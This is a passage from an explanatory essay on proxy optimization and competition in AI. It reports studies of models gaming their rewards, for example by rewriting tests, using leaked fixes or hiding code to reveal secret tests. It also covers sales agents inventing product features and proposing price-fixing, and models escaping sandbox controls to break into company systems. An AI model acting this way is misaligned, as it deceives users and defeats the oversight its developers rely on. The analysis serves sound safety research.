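Suppose there are two attributes, *a* and *b*, with a budget of *a* + *b* = 10. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, but the proxy counts only *a*. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of either attribute is very bad.

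| *a* | *b* | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

From an even split, the robot raises the proxy from 5 to 9 and then to 9.9, while true utility falls from 3.22 to 2.20 and then to about −0.01. The next step adds only 0.09 to the proxy and lowers true utility by 2.29. But a human who started with 1 of *a* and 9 of *b* would see true utility rise with the proxy until the even split, and so would have good reason to think the proxy worked.

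Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, true utility eventually falls below any given level *u* if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every *u*, the feasible states with true utility of at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that some attribute outside the proxy can fall below a threshold that depends on *u*. Both conditions hold in the example, because *b* can shrink towards zero and ln *b* has no lower bound.

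The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can go below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Even with no competitors, a website that optimizes a proxy counting only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

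Neth finds both conditions unsatisfactory. If *b* could not fall below 2, the robot would have to stop at (8, 2), where true utility is 2.77. That is a loss for someone who started at (5, 5) but a gain for someone who started at (1, 9), so the theorem doesn't show that a proxy will do harm in any actual case. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm under such a function.

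Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best attainable state, some attribute outside the proxy is above its lowest level, so maximizing the proxy never reaches the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition, under which maximizing the proxy also leaves things worse than they are now. If *b* cannot fall below 2, Minimal Balance holds because *b* is above that floor in the best state, (5, 5). Actual Balance holds if the starting state is (5, 5) but fails if it is (1, 9).

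Neth also measures the loss from maximizing the proxy as the gap in utility between the best attainable state and the one the proxy leads to, here 3.22 − 2.77 = 0.45. It would be worth giving up at most that much utility to find out the true utility function and maximize that instead.

### Reward hacking in single training runs

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and *reward hacking* means scoring well in a way they did not intend.

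*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells early cases that DeepMind researchers collected in 2020, including a boat that circled to collect bonuses and never finished its race. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton later studied reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then do the scoring themselves. Neth notes that they found the pattern in the table above, in which true quality began to fall while the proxy kept rising.

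The recent evidence comes mostly from language models that write code. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model could edit both the file for its answer and the file that held the test. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed, and the true reward was 1 if the arithmetic was right. The researchers kept the true reward out of training so they could see when the two rewards differed.

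Two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning began without preliminary training. The other six got better at the puzzle, so a flawed proxy doesn't always fail. The researchers then gave the resistant models preliminary training on about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2 percent) that passed only because o4-mini cheated. Those were enough to make several of the models cheat once reinforcement learning resumed. One cheated on 96 percent of the puzzles, nearly always by rewriting the test, and some models abandoned correct methods they had already learned. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly ever cheated despite the same preliminary training.

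*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a loophole that the developers tried to close, unlike the one Khalifa and colleagues built on purpose. They trained a model to fix real bugs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and the correct fixes are often public. Before training, they removed the known routes to those fixes. Late in the run, as the model became more capable, it found new ones, such as reconnecting to GitHub or downloading a project's history. The team couldn't cut off the internet, because the model needed it to install software, so they blocked any command that combined a project's address with a download tool. After reading through the model's attempts, they judged that the hacking had effectively stopped. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *Maco-RL* (2026) describe similar leaks and repairs.

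Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the cause. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often. This is only one pair of models, but both were given identical tasks, so the tasks can't explain the difference.

Cheating can also spoil the tests people use to judge a finished model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the longest tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it hid code in its submissions that would reveal the secret tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with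 a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if METR threw those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

Asking a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts, whether or not the instructions ended with a request not to cheat. A request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the figure to 95 percent. Newer models may follow such requests more often. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20 percent when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent, and on 37.5 percent when told not to. These rates probably overstate how often either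 model cheats in ordinary work, since the only alternative in these tests was to fail.

It is also unclear whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests, but it found no clear relationship between cheating and capability.

A reward can also change things that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that first became obvious after the launch of GPT-5.1, when ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. One optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The reward meant to encourage its playful style had given higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI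 checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably helped by later training on the models' own outputs. It was harmless, and it was easy to spot because the word appeared in the answers themselves.

### Updating the proxy, stopping early and waiting

The human in the model doesn't have to keep the same proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the rate at which spending more of the budget on it raises true utility. At (1, 9) the sensitivity of *a* is 1 and that of *b* is 1/9, so a proxy that counts only *a* is the right one for the moment. At (5, 5) the two are equal and the robot should stop. They prove that optimizing a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility for a while, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, and that a human who keeps changing the proxy in time can get a series of these gains.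 *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points to a similar practice in business, where people sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more.

Neth objects that this human would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and somebody who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. The Qwen team could repair their reward because the cheating left readable traces, such as a GitHub address in a command.

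A less demanding plan is to optimize a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. Neth thinks this is plausible for both public policy and AI. People only need to tell whether true utility is going up or down, although even that can be hard if the damage comes late or has several possible causes. The AI system also has to let people switch it off.

Developers may be able to predict some hacking before it happens. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used a handful of smaller training runs to forecast when hacking would take over in a larger one. For training plans that were new to their simulator, the forecast of when hacking would typically start was off by 11.3 percent. But the starting point varied substantially even between repeats of the same run, and the method covers only hacking that a developer can already detect.

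The remaining option is patience, which is easier for a developer without competitors, who can run the robot slowly and check on it often. Suppose the robot moves 0.1 units a day from *b* to *a*, starting from the even split. A human who checks on *b* after 10 days finds the world at (6, 4), with a true utility of 3.18, and has lost almost nothing. A human who is too busy keeping up with a rival to check until day 40 finds it at (9, 1), with a true utility of 2.20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee similarly requires that the robot not change the world too quickly for the human to react.

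But if the human can't observe *b* at all, a slower robot reaches the same bad outcome later. The delay helps only if the developer uses it to find out what the proxy leaves out.

The checks can also stop working. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning and so had not pushed it to hide its intentions. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. A patient developer who saw a month of clean results would also have to wonder whether the model had learned to hide its misbehavior.

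### Repairing failures that have a test

AI may make the repairs much faster. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

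Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again. Chen and colleagues calculated the score by multiplying the results of three to five public tests and taking a root, so that no agent could win by neglecting a test. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, instead of the 53 percent that an ordinary average would give.

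The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

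In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. So a developer may be able to use one model to help align a stronger successor.

Chen and colleagues caught agents hacking their own reward in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method.

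The ability to follow instructions also fell, less visibly, in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The agents earned nothing for preserving it, although a separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged it. That check could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten models declined by chance. The ability behaved much like *b* in the model, with a floor lower than anyone would have chosen.

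This is good evidence that one developer can repair a failure once it has several decent tests, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has measured. The unseen tests put the *same* failure in a new setting, and the improvement didn't carry over even to those when the agents trained against a single test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother writing one. The agents then have no score to improve. Someone first has to notice the problem and decide that it matters, as a safety researcher did with the goblins. That takes the kind of research judgment tested in *TASTE*, where the best model did only a little better than chance.

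Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow on failures that appear only over days of independent work, because an agent can't try hundreds of repairs if each trial takes a week.

### Would a developer without rivals have waited?

Someone who blames competition can accept all of this and still object that most of these models came from companies with rivals. A company without rivals might have released its models later and tested them for longer. The goblins fit this view quite well. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, but GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, so the new model showed the same pattern. Without commercial pressure, OpenAI could have delayed the new model by a few months and avoided the problem.

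*Countdown-Code* offers some support to each side. The models cheated although the researchers had no product to ship, so reward hacking doesn't need a market. But when the researchers removed the dishonest examples before training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. A careful developer with time to spare could do the same, provided they had an exact way to tell honest solutions from dishonest ones. Arithmetic puzzles can be checked this way, but a developer who wants a model to give good advice has no comparable test.

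The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether extra time would reveal failures that have no test yet. Companies could help settle this by publishing, for each model they postpone, which problems their staff found during the delay and which were found only after release. But companies tend to delay the models they are already worried about, so these records would be hard to compare with those of models released on schedule.

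Researchers could test this more cleanly by planting hidden flaws in copies of one model and giving some teams two weeks to find them and others six months. If the slower teams found nearly all the flaws, haste would explain most of the flaws that reach the public, and an agreement to slow down would help a great deal. If both groups missed the same flaws, a developer with no rivals would have released them too.

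## The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment (2025)

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained language models to win customers, votes and likes, and found that the models mostly became more misleading as they became more popular. They took the name from Alexander's essay, as the linguistics blog Language Log worked out from their bibliography in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025). El and Zou blame market competition and warn of a race to the bottom, although no rival took part in the training.

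### Training on an audience's favourites

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to write persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source.

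Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz. Each character read two texts, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the texts.

In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two texts about the same item and the audience voted. El and Zou discarded the losing text and trained the model to write more like the winning one. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two texts.

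Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on the test items. A model that hadn't improved would win half the choices, so El and Zou reported gains as percentage points above 50.

"Moloch's Bargain" measured harm separately, by asking GPT-4o questions about the texts. For sales pitches, the question was about unfair or deceptive business practices. "Disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source, "populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back", and "unsafe encouragement" meant glamorizing dangerous or illegal acts. The table gives the share of texts with each harm, with the relative change in brackets.

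| Harm | Model | Before training | Gain from rejection fine-tuning | Harm after | Gain from text feedback | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | +0.08 | 1.43% (+57.1%) | +0.52 | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | +6.26 | 2.41% (+5.7%) | +5.93 | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | +2.41 | 6.97% (+22.3%) | +3.04 | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
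| | Llama | 5.08% | +4.16 | 6.41% (+26.2%) | +4.87 | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | +2.41 | 30.01% (+12.5%) | +3.04 | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | +4.16 | 24.45% (+6.2%) | +4.87 | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | +5.44 | 3.97% (+139.2%) | +7.51 | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | +2.82 | 6.64% (−14.7%) | +2.43 | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
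| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | +5.44 | 1.69% (+5.6%) | +7.51 | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | +2.82 | 1.24% (+26.5%) | +2.43 | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

### How solid are the harms?

Eighteen of the 20 changes are increases, but most are small. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation means that GPT-4o flagged about 27 pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. If each pitch is an independent draw, two such counts would typically differ by about seven through chance alone. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more, from about 17 posts to 41 after rejection fine-tuning and 49 after text feedback. By this rough measure, these are the only two increases in the table that clearly exceed chance. (The false numbers could be close to the truth. In El and Zou's example, a post written after text feedback put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article put it at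 78 or more.) So many small increases are still suggestive when taken together, but less so than increases in 18 separate experiments would be, because both training methods start from the same two models.

El and Zou's margins of error come from running GPT-4o three times over the texts, so they measure only how consistent the judge was. They don't account for how much the results would change with new texts or a new round of training.

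In a second version of the experiment, El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles listing only age, sex, education, income, and whether the person lived in a city or the country. The instructions to the untrained models didn't mention the audience, so their texts should have been about as harmful as before. Yet Qwen's rate of social media disinformation before training rose from 1.66 to 2.70 percent, and Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.86 percent. Without any training, Llama's rate changed almost as much between the two versions as it had with training in the first.

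The gains in popularity also appeared with the second audience, and were often larger. Populism rose again in all four cases, by 19.3 percent on average, and so did misrepresentation, by 18 percent. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four cases. El and Zou conclude that the effect is real but depends on the audience and the kind of harm, which seems fair.

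The paper's abstract is less careful, and two of its three comparisons mix results from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3 percent increase from Llama after rejection fine-tuning with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.26 percent and deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, while text feedback raised them by 5.93 and 14 percent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes after text feedback with Qwen's rises of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism after rejection fine-tuning, when Qwen gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from Qwen after text feedback.

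The abstract also reports gains in percentage points but harms as relative increases, which makes the harms look larger. A Language Log commenter complained about the "spurious precision" of the 188.6 percent figure.

There is a further problem with calling this a bargain, which is that deception can't have bought most of the popularity. Text feedback raised the share of Llama's pitches with misrepresentation by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had gone from winning half its votes to winning all of them, Llama's win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, and it rose by 5.9. The same calculation for Qwen's social media disinformation explains at most 1.6 of its 7.5 points. Populism could explain more of the gains in elections. But it looks as if a seller could have thrown away every pitch GPT-4o objected to and kept nearly all the new customers. (Exaggeration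 too mild for GPT-4o to notice may have helped too.)

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people and 49 products. The result is still decent evidence that pitches GPT-4o mini chooses more often also appeal more to people. El and Zou didn't ask participants whether anything in the pitches had misled them.

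### Where is the rival?

During training, the same model writes both of the texts put to a vote, and both describe the same product. A company with no competitors could train its model this way, by showing customers two versions of an advertisement and keeping the more popular one. The model's instructions don't mention a competitor either. The model faces a competitor only in the test after training, and that competitor is its own earlier version.

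El and Zou demonstrate proxy optimization. The instructions asked for a truthful text that people like, and the audience's approval is the proxy for it. This is close to the reward hacking that developers see in single training runs. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) identify earlier work by Marcus Williams and colleagues as the closest parallel in which a model serves only one party. In that work, models trained on users' feedback learned to manipulate particular users.

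Rivalry could still explain why anyone would train a model like this. Suppose two shops both use Llama and split 100 customers evenly. If one trains its model with text feedback, it gets 56 customers and the other gets 44. If both do, they are presumably back to 50 each, with slightly more misleading pitches. Owners who dislike misleading people, but not enough to give up six customers, are in the same trap as the car-seat makers. El and Zou's figures are consistent with this story, but El and Zou did not test what happens when the second shop responds.

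A rule that bound both shops would get them out of the trap. OpenAI already has such a rule for elections. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI rejected the job, though it accepted the sales and social media data.

### A control that separates rivalry from the proxy

The simulated shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't change. An owner of both shops would have had no reason to train either model. A better experiment would let shoppers buy neither product, so that even a monopolist could gain by persuading them to buy.

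Researchers could then pair two sellers of similar products, each using its own copy of the same model. In the *rivals* condition, each seller tries two pitches against the other's latest pitch and trains on whichever sells more of its own product. The *common owner* condition is the same, except that each seller trains on whichever pitch leads to higher *combined* sales. This is a small-scale version of the single-actor test, at least for the sellers. Suppose 1 percent of pitches were misleading before training, 4 percent after training with a common owner, and 5 percent after training with rivals. Of the four-percentage-point increase with rivals, three points would come from using sales as the measure and one from rivalry.

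The experiment should run both conditions twice, first with shoppers who see only the pitch, and then with shoppers who learn the facts after buying and return anything falsely described. Returns would count against sales, making sales a better proxy. If rivalry did harm only with the first kind of shopper, the harm would be due to sales being a faulty measure.

Picking the best of ten pitches is stronger optimization than picking the best of two, so every condition has to use the same number of candidates and rounds. The experiment also needs far more texts. Researchers would need about 7,700 pitches in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. They should also repeat the training several times.

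With more than two sellers, they could also vary how many use the trained model. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites try to get AI search engines to show them, recommends testing at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent adoption, because the first adopter's advantage may disappear once everyone else adopts too.

### When competition helps the user

The rivals might not do worse than the common owner. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that competition among badly aligned AI systems can serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned system would, if some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to the user's.

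Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and that only the AI systems can tell which drug a patient needs. The right drug is worth 10 points to a patient and the wrong one 4. Each company's system benefits when patients do better, but it also gains 8 points when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and loses 8 when the doctor prescribes the other.

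| Average per patient | Doctor gives everyone drug A | Doctor knows who needs which drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit | 7 | 10 |
| Company A's system | 15 | 10 |
| Company B's system | −1 | 10 |
| Average of the two systems | 7 | 10 |

The doctor would learn nothing useful from company A's system alone, because A does better when everyone gets its drug. But company B's system gains 11 points by telling the truth, so it will. The commercial interests cancel out in the average, leaving exactly the patient's benefit.

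Collina and colleagues call the general condition *market alignment*. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s. Market alignment holds if there are nonnegative weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant *c*, such that Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* is within some small error *ε* of *u*(*a*, *y*) for every action and state. Geometrically, the user's utility, give or take a constant, lies in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities (the region they enclose), though no single provider's utility has to be close to it.

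The proof starts from any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and supposes that one provider switches to advising the user perfectly. It assumes that the result would be the same whichever provider switched, which holds if perfect advice is enough to teach the user the best action. No provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average is almost the user's own utility, so the user can't gain much from the switch and must already be within 2*ε* of the utility that perfect advice would give.

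The condition fails easily. If many patients need no drug and both companies profit from any prescription, no choice of weights cancels their shared interest in overprescribing. A third system sponsored by an insurer, which loses money on prescriptions, might restore the balance.

Sellers who care only about sales fail it too. If each of two sellers gets 1 point when the customer buys its product and 0 otherwise, their average is half a point whichever product the customer buys, so the average doesn't reflect which product is better for the customer. The drug companies' systems differ because they also give some weight to the patient's health.

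The user in this model is also very capable: she knows how each system behaves, can question all of them and draws the right conclusions. In another version, she tries each system and sticks with the one that serves her best, which requires her to measure how well each one actually served her. El and Zou's shoppers, by contrast, chose a pitch based on how it read. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention, and no shopper found out what the case was made of.

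As a first check on whether market alignment is realistic, Collina and colleagues wrote one prompt to stand for a person's ethical views and had a model reword it 100 times. The best weighted combination of these versions matched the original much better than any single version did. The errors in the rewordings were fairly random, though, whereas companies that all profit from the same thing will tend to err in the same direction. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users, with a weaker condition that also covers providers who care mainly about how many users take some action.

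Merging the two drug companies would also protect the patient, since an owner of both wouldn't care which drug the doctor chose. In the single-actor test, we imagine such a merger. But real competition may instead create a monopoly, with company A driving company B out of business, and the same reasoning wouldn't apply then.

### AI sellers with real competitors

Several experiments from 2026 put AI sellers into markets with actual rivals, though they mostly instructed the models to compete rather than training them to.

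*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying the rivalry. The researchers built markets from real product catalogues and controlled how many products were sold by several competing merchants. Merchants with distinctive products invented almost nothing, while those in crowded markets invented a great deal. This is the best evidence here that rivalry has an effect of its own. But crowding also changes what a merchant can truthfully say to stand out, and a common owner would have no reason to make one merchant's listing beat another's.

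In a separate test, merchants were told to list only real features while under competitive pressure. They still invented between 63 and 80 percent of the features they added. But one version of the pressure included an instruction to "ignore generic disclaimers", and another stated that beating competitors was their only objective. A model that lied in those versions may have been following the more forceful instruction rather than putting rivalry ahead of honesty.

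*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares the effects of different financial pressures on simulated sellers. When sellers had to back their claims with warrants as well as maintain a reputation, deception nearly vanished, even when they faced higher fees or a debt crisis. In a price war, deception returned to about the level seen in markets that relied on reputation alone. This suggests that pressure from rivals may be harder to contain than other financial pressure.

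In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) found no such link with money trouble. They examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending machines for a simulated year, and classed 12.6 percent as misaligned. About two thirds of those contained false claims, and about a fifth proposed or hinted at fixing prices or dividing the market. Agents with falling revenue did not appear more likely to send misaligned emails, though the estimate is very imprecise. Agents were more likely to send them when they were low on stock or had recently received one from the same competitor. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, since none of the reasoning available for them confirmed an intention to deceive. Every agent had competitors, so the study can't show how the agents would have behaved alone.

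Tang and colleagues kept the competition the same and changed the model. They gave each of twenty real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, an AI seller whose only goal was to get buyers to choose its tool more often. The buyers were also AI agents and saw only the sellers' descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

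Sellers on all five models began to exaggerate what their tools could do. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until nobody could tell the tools apart, and buyers often took whichever came first in the list. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, barely better than choosing at random. One tool was a database of sellers' contact details that couldn't answer any of the questions. It got no customers while its description was accurate, but up to 53 a round when its seller described it as a product search tool.

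A single owner of all ten tools would have gained nothing from this, since each question went to exactly one tool and they all charged the same price. The harm therefore passes the single-actor test, unlike the harm in El and Zou's experiment. But it isn't a trap for all the sellers, because those with useless tools gained from it.

The aligned-systems test is harder to apply. Tang and colleagues note that the sellers did only what their vendors had asked, and the people who suffered were somebody else's users. If a vendor wants to win customers by any means, a system that does what the vendor wants will exaggerate. In the milder markets, the models protected buyers by refraining from exaggeration anyway, which is more than intent alignment requires.

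When Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools returned, buyers succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent over the same rounds without it. The sellers were competing just as directly in both cases. Because a vendor might leave the sentence out, Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace publish its own records of what each tool returns.

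Yang and colleagues tried to improve the measure without knowing the truth about any product. Their marketplace lowers a merchant's rating when complaints exceed the number that honest merchants get by mistake, and merchants with lower ratings sell less. The penalty alone barely changed what the AI merchants wrote, but it worked when a merchant whose rating had fallen was also told to reverse its last change and kept that lesson in later rounds. The rate of invented features then fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Honest merchants lost no sales, whereas they lost 9 percent under a simpler penalty that counted every complaint.

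## The race between AI companies and the pauses of 2026

The sellers in these markets used AI models built by other companies, which are also rivals of one another. People who worry about AI probably call the race between these companies a multipolar trap more often than any other race. The usual account is that each company would like to spend longer on safety but fears that a less careful rival would get ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts at least part of this account. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute.

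Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work, though no law or treaty forced them to. Companies in a multipolar trap should find this very hard to do.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the usual account into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, however careful the losers were.

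A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so the teams settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at total safety (*s* = 1) if *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

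Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1, which means that dropping every precaution gives a team as large an advantage as the most capable possible team has over the least capable.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
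|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Here the risk usually rises with more teams, and it falls with less enmity or a higher *µ*. When *µ* is higher, a team gains relatively little by cutting corners. Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then take most of the risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

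Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader, with safety level *s*, is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by accepting a safety level Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader is any safer than that, the runner-up does better by undercutting it, so a leader with a bigger lead can be safer.

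If all the teams merged, the single team would have no competitors and would choose total safety, so the race passes the single-actor test. But this result follows partly from the model's assumption that a team can always remove all the risk by going slowly enough. The model leaves out faults that even a careful team would miss.

### Two pauses, a delay and a shelved model

OpenAI was the first company to pause. On 18 August, Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gave two reasons for concern. The first was an incident during internal tests of hacking ability, in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems. According to OpenAI's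 *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. The second reason was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

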